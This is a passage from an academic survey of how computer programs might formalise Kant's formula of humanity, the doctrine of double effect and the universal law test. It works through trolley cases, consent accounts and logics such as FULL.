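Only Reading 1 with the entries in the middle row separates the two cases the way most people do. A modeller could get those entries by recording an effect only where something physically reaches the person. The lever moves the trolley, and only the trolley touches the worker. But some effects, such as losing money to a fraudster, involve no contact, so the modeller would need another rule for those.

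### Flowers, promises and talents

Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Alice's happiness affects her and brings about Bob's goal, so she is a means. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness, so Alice is not an end, and giving her the flowers is impermissible. The gift would be permissible if Bob also aimed to make Alice happy. Lindner and Bentzen point out that utilitarianism and double effect would allow the gift in either case.

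They accept that this makes the rule demanding. A taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among her goals, and someone who fights off a murderer must aim at something good for the murderer, such as keeping him out of jail. But most passengers think only about reaching the station, and few people would say that a passenger who pays the fare wrongs the driver. Reading 1 is a plausible account of using someone, but the rule does not match the ordinary distinction between using someone and merely using them.

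The rule gives more familiar verdicts on three other cases:

- **False promise.** Bob borrows $100 from Alice, intending to keep it forever. The loan affects her and leads to his goal, which is bad for her. Borrowing is impermissible under both readings.
- **Amputation.** Bob has his leg amputated to save his life. The amputation is bad for him, but his survival is a goal and good for him, so it is permissible. Lindner and Bentzen note that double effect, strictly applied, would never allow a bad means.
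- **Drowning.** Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. Both actions are permissible under both readings, because Bob does not use Alice by going about his business.

To explain why Bob should rescue Alice, Lindner and Bentzen add a *meritorious principle*: among the permissible actions, choose one whose goals benefit the most patients. The principle favors rescuing Alice because that action has a goal that is good for her, while refraining has no goals.

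The result that Bob may refrain depends on how the modeller writes the equation. Lindner and Bentzen use *drown* := *accident* and not *rescue*. An intervention that sets *refrain* to false does not make *rescue* true, so Alice still drowns and refraining is not a cause of her death. But exactly one of the two actions is true in every situation, so a modeller could equally write *drown* := *accident* and *refrain*. With this equation, setting *refrain* to false saves Alice, and refraining becomes impermissible under Reading 2. The two equations give *drown* the same value in every situation the model allows and differ only under intervention.

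The requirement to treat people as ends can also be too easy to meet, because the harm an agent uses as a means does not have to be one of her goals. Suppose the bystander in Footbridge also wants people to remember the large man as a hero, and the modeller records this as good for him. One goal now benefits him and none harms him, so pushing him is permissible under both readings.

Lindner and Bentzen could not reproduce Kant's verdict on one of his own examples. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thinks Bob has a duty to develop his talent. Enjoying life and making art both benefit Bob, so neither the rule nor the meritorious principle favours art. Adding an audience that would enjoy his work would produce the right verdict, but for a different reason than Kant's, since Kant thinks Bob owes this duty to himself. Kant says that laziness fails to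 advance humanity, but Lindner and Bentzen could not tell what advancing humanity involves beyond people feeling happy.

### Using someone and pushing past them

An usher at a concert sees a small child about to fall from a balcony and pushes a spectator aside to reach her. The push affects the spectator and brings about the usher's goal, so the spectator is a means under Reading 1. But the usher does not seem to use the spectator, who is simply in the way.

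By the philosopher Samuel Kerstein's definition, an agent uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with that person to achieve an end, and intends the person's presence or participation to contribute to it. The usher therefore does not use the spectator. The usher did not intend the spectator's presence to help, and would have reached the child more easily if the spectator had stayed at home.

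A program could approximate this by adding a variable for whether the person is present. In Footbridge, the five die if the large man is absent, because there is no one to push. In Switch, pulling the lever saves the five whether or not the lone worker is there. These results do not depend on which events the modeller lists as affecting the person, so the extra entry for pulling the lever would not change them. The program would also have to check that the agent was counting on the person's presence, which requires a definition of intention.

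Theft is a harder case because a thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car may never think about its owner, and the plan would work just as well if the owner did not exist. Yet Kant lists attacks on other people's property as cases of using them merely as means. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, prefers Kerstein's definition partly because it covers using "some aspect of" a person, which she takes to include their property. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, defends her own definition, which depends on whether the other person serves the agent's ends in the agent's practical reasoning. She says that a thief who uses something that belongs to someone, whether a bag or a kidney, thereby uses that person. Under either definition, the program needs information about who owns what, which raises the same difficulty about unjust property rules as the ventilator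 cases.

### Sharing the agent's end

Kant's remark about the lender suggests that we treat people merely as means if they cannot share the end for which we use them, but it is hard to say what "cannot" means here.

If saying that someone cannot share an end means that sharing it is logically impossible, the test seems to work for the false promise. Someone who hands over money with the aim of never getting it back is giving it away, not lending it. But the test misses a mugger who demands $100 at gunpoint. His victim might, by coincidence, have been planning to give that man $100 and failed to recognise him, so it is logically possible for the victim to share the mugger's end.

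Christine Korsgaard suggests instead that people cannot share an end if the agent's behaviour prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to it. A program applying this test would need data on what each person was aware of and could have refused. In one counterexample, some inexperienced young men get lost on a mountain late in the day and secretly follow another hiker down, hiding from him because they are embarrassed. He has no chance to choose whether to help them, but it is hard to believe that they wrong him. Lina Papadaki's version of the test excludes this case by requiring that the person have a right to make the choice, so a program would also need a list of rights.

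A more promising version appeals to practical rationality. People cannot share an end if pursuing it would block another end that they have and would not give up even if they knew what was at stake. The lender wants to pay his rent, so it would be irrational for him to aim at never getting his money back. A healthy patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart. Applying this test requires knowing what ends each person has, which ends block others, and what each person would give up. These are all descriptive facts, though they are hard to find out.

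Competition is a problem for this version. In *Treating Others Merely as Means*, Kerstein (2009) discusses a tennis tournament. Each player aims to win, so neither can rationally share the other's end. Under this version, a player who follows every rule would therefore still be using her opponent merely as a means.

### Possible consent

Onora O'Neill focuses on the other half of Kant's remark, that the lender cannot agree. In her view, people can consent to something only if they could avert or modify it by refusing. Deception prevents this because the lender does not know what he would be refusing, and coercion prevents it because the mugger will take the money anyway. A program could test whether someone can consent by setting their answer to "no" and checking whether the agent still goes ahead. To detect deception, it would also need to represent what the person knows about the plan.

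In the best-known counterexample, from Kerstein, a jogger collapses unconscious in a park and a passer-by gives him CPR. The jogger cannot refuse, so the test implies that the passer-by uses him merely as a means. It also implies that a police officer making a lawful arrest uses the suspect merely as a means, because the suspect cannot prevent the arrest by objecting.

One repair is to count only cases in which the agent has made consent impossible. This excuses the passer-by, who did not cause the collapse, but it also excuses a man who rapes someone whom a stranger has drugged.

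On Korsgaard's version, an action treats someone merely as a means when the nature of the action makes their consent impossible. Kleingeld objects that this misses the case of a surgeon who kills an unwilling man for his organs. A radical altruist could agree to that operation, so the action does not by its nature rule out consent.

Derek Parfit interprets Kant as asking what people could *rationally* consent to. He argues that the large man in Footbridge could rationally agree to die to save five people, so pushing him would not violate the principle. Parfit treats this as a reason to reject the principle. Most Kantians instead reject the interpretation, because it would let agents override a person's actual refusal. The program would also need a normative input, a theory of what people have good reason to accept.

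Kerstein's *hybrid account* combines possible consent with end-sharing. Roughly, an agent uses someone merely as a means if the agent cannot reasonably believe either that the person can consent or that the person can share the agent's end. The jogger cannot consent but can share the end of staying alive, and the tennis player cannot share her opponent's end but can refuse to play, so neither meets this condition. Kerstein makes an exception for victims who use their attackers in self-defence, for example by shoving one mugger into another to escape.

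The program would need information about both parties' ends, the opportunities for refusal and what the agent could reasonably believe. The standard for reasonable belief is not a moral one, so the account is still an attempt to define mere use without presupposing duties. Lawful arrest remains a problem, because when police arrest a driver for speeding, the driver cannot refuse and does not share their end. The exception does not apply, since the driver did not use anybody by speeding.

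### Consent as a condition of the use

Kleingeld thinks that what matters is how consent figures in the agent's reasoning. On her account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if and only if the agent:

1. uses the person as a means to the agent's ends, and
2. does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's genuine actual consent to being used in that way for that end.

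Her example is a genocidal dictator who forces prisoners into dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a committed utilitarian, consents because he thinks the results will help humanity. The dictator does not care whether he consents and would have used him anyway, so the dictator uses him merely as a means, as with the other prisoners. A program could detect this by changing his answer to "no" and checking whether the dictator would still use him.

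That test fails in a second version of the case, where the dictator finds it funny to select only prisoners who consent. She would leave the prisoner alone if he refused. Kleingeld still holds that she treats him merely as a means, because her restriction is a whim and not a moral principle. The program would therefore need information about why the agent makes consent a condition, as well as whether she does. Her reason is still a fact about her psychology, since someone can report that another person acts on a moral principle without endorsing that principle.

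On Kleingeld's account, a false belief about consent excuses an agent only if the agent is not responsible for holding it. Kleingeld describes a careful researcher who believes that all her subjects have consented, although one subject's identical twin gave consent in her place. The researcher does not use that subject merely as a means. But a man may use a woman merely as a means if he believes that she consents to sex when he should have realized from her visible discomfort that she does not. To apply the account, a program would have to determine both what the agent believes and whether any mistaken belief is the agent's own fault.

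The account also separates the agent's reasoning from the outward action. Suppose a man gives an unconscious jogger CPR only because he wants to become famous. Kleingeld says he wrongly uses the jogger merely as a means, but that giving CPR is still permissible. Lindner and Bentzen's rule cannot make this distinction. The jogger's survival affects her and causes the man's fame, which is his only goal. The case therefore has the same structure as the flowers example, and the rule forbids him to save her.

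A different objection uses an example from Japa Pallikkathayil. You look out of the window to see whether pedestrians are wearing coats, so that you can decide what to wear. You use them as a source of information and do not make this use conditional on their consent. Fahmy argues that Kleingeld's account therefore implies that looking is wrong, although it seems harmless.

### Mere use as the violation of a duty

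Fahmy concludes that consent matters only when someone owes another person a duty that consent can waive. She calls such duties *consent-sensitive*. The duty not to take a neighbour's car is one, because the neighbour can lend it. Other duties are *consent-insensitive*, and hold whatever the other person agrees to. On her account, mere use requires two things, which together are enough:

1. The agent uses another person as a means.
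2. In doing so, the agent violates a duty of either kind owed to that person.

Taking the neighbour's car without asking satisfies both conditions. The passer-by who gives CPR violates no duty to the jogger and fulfils a duty to help people who cannot look after themselves. A police officer who makes a lawful arrest without excessive force is doing what the job requires. Looking at coats in the street is harmless unless it violates some claim to privacy that pedestrians have.

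Fahmy's most controversial cases involve consent to serious harm. She adapts a proposal by the legal theorist Victor Tadros that you cannot authorise others to do something to you if it would be wrong to do it to yourself for the same purpose. For Kant, people have dignity because they are capable of morality. Killing yourself for some optional purpose destroys that capacity, so it violates a duty to yourself. Fahmy infers that nobody else may kill you for such a purpose, even if you consent. She allows that some assisted dying may be permissible, especially when the patient is about to lose the capacity for morality anyway. Someone who thinks that people may do as they like with their own lives will reject the premise that killing yourself violates a duty to yourself.

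The next table applies the accounts to five cases. "Yes" means that, under that account, the person is treated merely as a means. In the third case, the driver objects to the arrest. In the last case, a surgeon kills a willing donor to save others and would have stopped if the donor had refused.

| Account | Footbridge | CPR for the jogger | Arrest for speeding | Looking at coats | Killing a willing donor |
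|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 plus the "end" test | yes, if the collision affects him | no | yes | no | yes |
| End-sharing, rational version | yes, if he would not give up his life | no | yes | no | no |
| Possible consent, O'Neill's version | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hybrid | yes, if he would not give up his life | no | yes | no | no |
| Consent as a condition | yes | no, according to Kleingeld | no, according to Kleingeld | yes, according to Fahmy | no, if the surgeon's condition is a moral principle |
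| Duty-based | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The entries for the hybrid account use the 2009 version. Fahmy believes that looking at pedestrians' coats to decide what to wear is also wrong on Kerstein's account, but pedestrians can easily share the end of dressing for the weather.

In every column, the duty-based account gives the verdict that Fahmy considers correct. This is weak evidence for it, because anyone with different views about duties could use the same definition to get different verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that accounts of this kind can be no clearer than the moral notions they contain.

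Pallikkathayil proposes a related account, on which someone who violates others' rights or expresses a denial of their equal standing treats them merely as means. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* object that this account covers people whom the agent does not use, such as a bystander whom a fleeing criminal shoves aside. Fahmy avoids this objection by requiring that the agent both use the person and violate a duty.

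### Whether the facts are enough

If Fahmy is right, no program can work out from non-moral facts alone that one person is using another merely as a means. Someone who looks at people's coats in the street and someone who looks through a neighbour's bedroom window to see what she is wearing both get information from people who have not consented and cannot prevent it. The program could record that the neighbour is in her bedroom, but this makes no difference until someone adds the rule that people have a claim to privacy there. Supervenience implies that there is some factual difference wherever duties differ, but the program cannot use it to work out which facts give rise to duties.

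Fahmy's account also reverses the usual order of explanation. A program would need information about some of people's duties before it could apply the rule against mere use, so a designer could not rely on the rule to derive them all. Fahmy accepts this and compares mere use with wrongful coercion. To judge whether someone who gave in to a threat was wrongfully coerced, one has to know what the two people owed each other. She still thinks that duties can come from the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat humanity as an end, but she interprets that command through the idea of dignity, which is itself normative.

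Defenders of consent accounts can reply that Fahmy's counterexamples fail. According to Kleingeld, a passer-by who wants to save the jogger uses CPR as a means and does not use the jogger. Likewise, an officer whose aim is a lawful arrest achieves it directly and does not use the suspect to achieve something else. Fahmy finds this unconvincing because the rescuer cannot achieve her end without the jogger's body.

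Kleingeld has since added that even if the rescuer does use the jogger, consent may be presumed unless there is evidence against it, such as a living will. She presumes the jogger's consent because she considers this a better assumption, "morally speaking", than the alternatives. For arrests, she points to Kant's later political theory, in which the state's power to coerce rests partly on citizens' actual consent to its laws. Presuming the jogger's consent protects her account from the counterexample, but it adds a moral judgement to the program's inputs.

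A survey could supply the presumption instead. If nearly everyone would want CPR after collapsing, and hardly anyone minds a stranger noticing their coat, the program could presume consent in both cases without judging what is better. But even if most people in a town would agree to give a hungry stranger $5, that would not entitle him to take $5 from the pocket of someone asleep on a bench, because he could wake her and ask. The program would also need a rule, which the survey frequencies do not provide, for when it can presume consent instead of asking and how confident it has to be.

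In the case of the willing donor, a defender can reply instead that the surgeon acts wrongly by failing to treat the donor as an end, but does not use him *merely* as a means. Fahmy answers that this last category was supposed to identify wrongful ways of using people, and the defender's version leaves some of them out. But a narrower category could still be useful, because it would distinguish using people without their consent from harming people who agree to it, and those wrongs may need different remedies. It would be fully descriptive only if "genuine" consent were also descriptive, which depends on what makes consent valid.

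Kahn (2022), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, thinks the search for a definition is a mistake. He argues that Kant's verb *einstimmen*, usually translated as "agree" in the passage about the lender, is closer to "align". He lists twenty passages where Kant uses the word or its relatives, and in most of them "consent" would be strained or make no sense. He adds that servile people may consent to being mere means. The linguistic evidence concerns what Kant meant, so a consent test could still be good even if Kant never proposed it.

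Kahn himself thinks that mere use has no necessary and sufficient conditions. Recognising it requires understanding what an action means, which can depend on the agent's intentions, character and culture. He says that there is no "algorithmic, failsafe method" for applying the concept, and that consent tests require judgement too. If he is right, the program could not derive "merely as a means" from its other inputs, though a person could still judge each case and enter the result.

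## Combining the concepts into a verdict

A program that has worked out what caused a death and what the agent intended still needs a principle that turns those findings into a verdict. The doctrine of double effect uses the concepts of harm, cause, intention and means to do this. Kant's formula of universal law, a companion to his formula of humanity, instead depends on what the agent does, for what purpose, and whether the action would still serve that purpose if everyone did the same.

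### The conditions of double effect

Thomas Aquinas argued in the 13th century that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Later Catholic writers expanded this into four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, under which an action with both a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets all four. The short names for the conditions in the table are not Mangan's.

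| Name | Condition | What a program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The action is not bad in itself | a list of bad kinds of action |
| Intention | The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | the agent's intentions, and which effects are good or bad |
| Means | The bad effect does not produce the good one | causal relations, and which effects are good or bad |
| Proportion | There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect | a way to weigh harms against benefits |

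Causal relations and intentions may both be matters of fact, but the act and proportion conditions are explicitly normative, because applying them requires judging whether a kind of action is bad or whether a reason is good enough.

### Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version, an action complies with double effect over a chosen period if it satisfies five clauses:

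- F1: Nothing in the background knowledge forbids the action.
- F2: The action's net utility is above a chosen threshold.
- F3a: The agent intends at least one good effect.
- F3b: The agent intends no bad effect.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

They would also like to require that the agent prefer not to have to act, but they leave this out of the program because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

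The program tests whether one effect is a means to a later one by deleting every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the first, then checking whether the second still happens. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate Switch and Footbridge with two people on the main track instead of five. Turning the trolley in Switch still saves the two when the program deletes the lone worker. If it deletes the large man in Footbridge, nothing stops the trolley and the two die, so his death is a means to saving them.

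Deleting the man removes the collision along with the death, so the program avoids the closeness problem. But the test also counts harms as means when they contribute nothing to the good outcome. Suppose a doctor sends a courier through the rain with medicine for five patients, and the courier catches a cold on the way. Without her, the patients would die, so her cold counts as a means to saving them, and F4 forbids sending her. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition a first cut that is far from perfect.

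The program proves that turning the trolley satisfies all five clauses, and that pushing the man fails only F4. The moral inputs to these proofs are a utility of −1 for each death, a utility of 0 for everything else, and a threshold of 0.5. Turning the trolley causes one death and prevents two, so if each death counts once, its net utility is −1 + 2 = 1. This calculation treats doing nothing as the default, because an action prevents a death only relative to some alternative.

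The agent also starts with a duty to save the two people. The program infers from the agent's belief in this duty that the agent intends to save them. It has no information that anyone intends the large man's death, so pushing him satisfies F3b. The program never checks what else the agent's plan involves.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give another example, in which F3b does matter. Two self-driving systems each have to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Only that system's action violates double effect, although the situation and the utilities are the same for both. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can check whether a system complies without access to its intentions.

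### Triple effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not simulate Loop, but their test for means gives the same result there as in Footbridge. If the man were not on the side track, the trolley would loop back and kill the others, so double effect forbids pulling the lever. Yet most respondents in the 42-country study endorsed the sacrifice. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka's remark that most moral philosophers also find it permissible.

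Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain this. She distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. The bystander in Loop turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five. This creates a new problem, since the trolley would then reach them from the other direction, but the man's presence solves it. The bystander would not turn the trolley if the man were absent but, on Kamm's view, does not turn it in order to hit him. If the loop were empty and the bystander shoved a man onto it, the only point of the shove would be to have the trolley hit him, so the doctrine forbids it.

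Triple effect is more permissive than double effect, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list it among "increasingly stronger" versions of that doctrine. As they describe it, triple effect still forbids intending harm but allows using harm as a means. Removing F4 from their program would therefore permit the bystander to push the man in Footbridge, because the push violates only F4. Kamm's doctrine forbids that push. To reach the same verdict, the program would have to infer from the push itself that the agent intends the collision.

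Pereira and Saptawijaya's program implements Kamm's contrast by permitting turning the trolley when the man is already on the loop and forbidding shoving him there. But they wrote a separate ending for each case, and a rule that classifies only the ending with the shove as an intentional killing, so the program does not determine which side of Kamm's distinction a case falls on. Adding Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention would not solve this, because under it the bystander in Loop does intend the collision.

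### Keeping events apart from principles

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object to labels of this kind. They divide a moral program into four models:

- The action model works out which events happen and when.
- The causal model traces which events are consequences of which.
- The model of the Good gives events positive or negative weights.
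- The model of the Right applies principles such as double effect and returns verdicts.

Their example is a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients. Under one treatment, Gamma, 50 patients recover, 30 of them only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The doctor first counts an event as good if it is helpful. The designers then replace this with an account based on the right to life, which counts any event as good if it involves people and does not violate that right. Berreby and colleagues report the verdicts, and the net scores below follow from their rules.

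| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured / died / unchanged | 15 / 20 / 65 | 30 / 25 / 45 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Net score, helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Double effect, helpfulness | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Net score, right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Double effect, right to life | permissible | permissible | impermissible |

Gamma fails under both accounts because the deaths are a means to the cures. Alpha fails under the first account because it kills more people than it cures. It passes under the second account because the 65 patients who stay ill count in its favour, giving 15 + 65 − 20 = 60.

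The events are the same in both runs, so the designers can trace the new verdict on Alpha to the new account of the good. They can also apply rival principles to the same description. Under act utilitarianism, the right action is the one with the best overall results, which is Gamma on the first account of the good and Alpha on the second. If the designers had written a verdict beside each treatment instead, they could not make either comparison.

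Berreby and colleagues describe the action and causal models as entirely free of ethics, but the names of the events weaken that claim. The action model has events called "cure" and "kill", and one rule in the model of the Right forbids any action that leads to a "kill", which rules out all three treatments. Many people would hesitate to say that a doctor kills every patient who dies of a risky treatment, so calling the event a "kill" already answers a disputed question.

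The design also has no separate test for intention. Berreby and colleagues count a bad event as intended if and only if the agent uses it as a means. A doctor who chose Beta because he wanted 25 people to die would therefore comply with their version of double effect. They acknowledge that they handle intention only implicitly.

### Moral premises inside the conditions

The act condition can settle a case before the program considers any causes. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, stipulate that pushing the man in Footbridge is bad and that moving the switch is neutral. Pushing him therefore fails the act condition, and the means condition makes no difference to the verdict. They do not explain how to classify decisions, but remark that the classification depends on context, since denouncing a criminal differs from denouncing someone in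 1945. In Switch, it also depends on how the action is described. A list of prohibited acts might cover the bystander's action if it includes killing, but not if it includes only pushing people.

The means condition requires someone to decide which effects are bad, even though it looks more factual. Sarmiento and colleagues argue that formalising a situation is as hard as formalising a moral principle. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart-home program that illustrates the difficulty: it would not evacuate a house during a fire at night. Its designers had given people's safety a utility of 10 and the lights being on a utility of −1, to represent the use of resources. The occupants needed light to leave, so the lights were a means to their safety. Because the program counted the lights as a bad effect, double effect ruled out turning them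 on.

The designers could not agree on a remedy at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The cost is then a side effect, and the program can evacuate everyone. Both models describe the same fire and electricity bill, and differ only in where they place the −1. A defender of double effect could say that the doctrine was only meant to cover grave harms, such as death. The program would then need a list of grave harms, which is another moral input.

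In ordinary cases, the proportion condition often determines whether an act is permissible. For example, it forbids a doctor from treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. Bonnemains and colleagues simply assume that one death is proportional to saving five lives. For cases with several effects, they offer two criteria. The "democratic" criterion requires every bad effect to be proportional to some good effect, while the "elitist" criterion requires every good effect to have some bad effect proportional to it.

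The elitist criterion gives strange results. In one example, Sam considers killing a shopkeeper for a piece of candy. The bad effects are that he will go to jail and never have candy again. Neither is proportional to having the candy, so the killing fails both criteria. But Sam considers guilt proportional to having candy. If he would also feel guilty about the killing, it passes the elitist criterion, because one proportional bad effect is enough. The model leaves out the shopkeeper's death because it counts effects as bad only if the agent finds them undesirable.

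Critics of double effect object that its proportion condition is too vague to justify anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that once someone explains why a particular harm is permissible, for instance because the patient has consented to a risky operation, that reason alone justifies the harm. If they are right, a program could not get its verdicts from the four conditions until someone had added those reasons.

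### The universal law formula in FULL

Kant's formula tells people to act only on maxims that they can will as universal laws. A *maxim* is the principle on which someone acts, and Taylor Olson writes it as "I will do this action for this purpose". *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* introduced Olson's logic FULL in April 2026. FULL follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard in reading the formula as a test of effectiveness. A maxim is permissible if and only if the action would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted on the maxim. A rival reading forbids only actions that would become impossible in such a world. It forbids false promises, because nobody could make promises if the practice had collapsed, but it doesn't forbid murder, which would remain possible.

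Besides *Does*(*a*, *b*) for actions, FULL has three main expressions. *Causes*(φ, ψ) means that doing or omitting something, φ, makes ψ true. It implies that if φ is true, so is ψ. *Wills*(*a*, ψ) means that *a* aims at ψ, and nobody can will both ψ and its negation. *For*(φ, ψ) is a maxim, meaning that the agent does φ for the purpose of ψ. It implies that the agent does φ and wills ψ, and that φ causes ψ.

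Suppose Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan with a promise of repayment that she does not mean to keep. Her maxim is:

*For*(*Does*(*karli*, *falsePromise*(*jan*)), *HasTravelMoney*(*karli*))

To universalise it, FULL replaces the names with variables. The agent, and anything that the purpose names, become "every". Anything that only the action names becomes "some". The result is that every agent who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to some agent:

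∀*x* (*Wills*(*x*, *HasTravelMoney*(*x*)) → ∃*y* *Does*(*x*, *falsePromise*(*y*)))

The program then supposes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

### The false promise

Olson supplies three background facts:

- B1: Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the lender believes the promise.
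- B3: Lenders believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, this means that somebody makes a false promise.
2. By B3, no lender believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, promising does not get anyone travel money. FULL has a rule that agents will whatever follows from what they will, so Karli wills that her own false promise does not get her the money.
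4. Karli also wills her maxim. Acting for a purpose implies that the action causes it, so she wills that her false promise does get her the money.
5. These contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

None of the three facts contains a moral judgement. This supports Olson's claim that FULL needs no built-in moral intuition if it has enough non-normative background knowledge. But B3 is much too strong, because it implies that one false promise, by anyone to anyone, stops all lenders from believing all borrowers.

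Karli's own false promise is enough to do that. Her maxim commits her to willing both that she makes the promise and that it gets her the money, which B2 and B3 together make impossible. The maxim therefore contradicts itself before anyone universalises it, so Karli would fail the test even if nobody else wanted travel money.

B3 also rules out honest borrowing. Suppose a stranger once made a false promise to repay a loan. By B3, Jan does not believe Karli's honest promise, and by B2 the promise cannot get Karli the money. Her maxim of borrowing honestly is then contradictory too. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and that a later version will need to express "few" and "most".

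An earlier formalisation, Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), has a better premise. It assumes that if *everyone* utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. One liar doesn't destroy trust, so lying fails only when the program universalises it. The same premise lets the program permit jokes, because a liar needs somebody to believe the false statement, but a joke can still amuse people when nobody believes it.

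### Murder, help and Footbridge

Olson's proof about murder depends on the universal law. Karli wants to kill Jan, a rival candidate, so that she can get a job and keep it. Olson assumes that killing rivals secures a job only if nobody kills you, and that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. If everyone acted on her maxim, that person would kill her.

The contradiction depends on the fact about the other person. If Jan applied only to please her parents, and nobody else wants the job, Karli's maxim passes. Olson replies that Karli can never be completely certain that she has no competitors. But the murder would surely be wrong even if she were certain, and the proof leaves out what the murder does to Jan.

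Footbridge raises the same problem. The maxim is "I will push a heavy man off a bridge to save five people". If everyone with that purpose did this, heavy men would still stop trolleys, so FULL permits the push. A modeller could make the maxim fail by adding that people would start to avoid footbridges, leaving nobody to push. That added fact is non-normative, but it has little to do with why anyone objects to pushing the man.

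Olson's last case is the maxim of never helping others in order to have time for leisure. Everybody wants leisure, and nobody can stay alive without some help. If everyone acted on the maxim, nobody would help Karli and she would be dead, but she has to be alive to will anything. Olson infers that Karli must help somebody at some point. However, FULL defines obligation by negating the action and keeping the purpose, so it derives a duty to help someone *for the purpose of having leisure*. This result is awkward because Olson recommends FULL for evaluating people's reasons as well as their actions.

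### Willing whatever follows

Karli does not want lenders to stop trusting borrowers. To conclude that she nevertheless wills it, the proof needs the rule that agents will whatever follows from what they will, so the verdict depends on that rule as much as on the background facts. Olson defends the rule by arguing that people who commit themselves to a state of affairs, and know what it entails, also commit themselves to what it entails.

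This is plausible for commitment but not for intention, since the dentist's patient foresees pain without intending it. If a program used *Wills* as the test of intention in double effect, F3b would forbid every action with a foreseen bad effect, because none of those effects could be excused as a side effect. A program that applied both principles would need two operators, one for what agents intend and one for what they must accept to be consistent.

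The rule also makes some maxims with ordinary goals contradictory. Olson applies it to background facts, and in standard logic a known fact follows from anything. Suppose one background fact is that Karli has no travel money. Since she wills something, she also wills that she has no travel money. But her purpose is to have some, so her maxim is contradictory however she plans to get it. Any maxim that aims to change a background fact is contradictory for the same reason. Adding dates would solve this, because having no money on Monday is compatible with having some on Friday, but FULL's sentences do not include dates.

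### Choosing the maxim

FULL tests whatever maxim the modeller enters. Olson concedes that Jan's murder might pass the test if it is described as destroying a collection of cells, and that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement.

A maxim can also be so narrow that hardly anyone else could act on it. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes because a few lying John Does would not destroy trust. FULL blocks this example by leaving circumstances out of maxims and replacing names with variables, but it keeps the rest of the modeller's wording. If Karli's purpose is "to have money to visit a twin abroad", only people with twins abroad share it. Given a realistic premise about trust, false promises from so few people would not stop lenders from believing borrowers, and her maxim would pass.

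Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, propose a remedy that uses facts about the agent. Suppose an ambulance driver without a patient turns on her siren because heavy traffic is making her late for a meeting with her boss. Such circumstances are rare, so her plan would still work if every driver in them did the same. But if she would also use the siren to collect her children on time, her real reason is that punctuality is important, and if every driver acted on that reason, the city would crack down. Hooker and Kim therefore require the plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. This rules out most drivers who try to excuse themselves with a narrow maxim, but a driver who really would do it only for her boss still passes.

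## Getting from a plain story to a moral description

The programs that apply double effect start from a description in which somebody has already marked the agent's goals and the bad effects. Someone who hears a trolley story has to work these out. Here is a version of Switch:

*A runaway trolley is heading for five men. Hank is standing next to a lever, and he pulls it. The trolley turns onto a side track, where there is one man. The five men live and the one man dies.*

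Most people can judge at once whether Hank was allowed to pull the lever. Yet the story does not give his reason for pulling it, or mention means, side effects or offences. It does not even say that the trolley hit the man. The law professor John Mikhail gives the most detailed account of how people make such judgements in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He develops a remark by John Rawls, who compared people's sense of justice to a speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail proposes that people likewise have an unconscious *moral grammar*, which turns a story into a structured description and applies rules to that description.

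### Five conversions

Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, sets out the steps of the conversion. Applied to Hank's story, they go as follows:

1. **Time.** The reader picks out the events and puts them in order. Hank pulls the lever, the trolley turns, it misses the five, it hits the one man, and he dies.
2. **Causes.** The reader links the events. The pull turns the trolley, and the turn both spares the five and leads to the collision, which kills the man.
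3. **Good and bad effects.** A death counts as bad, and preventing a death counts as good.
4. **Goals.** Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the reader presumes that Hank is aiming at the good effect. Saving the five is therefore his end, whatever leads to it is a means, and the man's death is a side effect.
5. **Legal concepts.** The reader classifies some of the events as wrongs of a kind that lawyers would recognise. Making a trolley hit a man without his consent is battery, and killing him is homicide.

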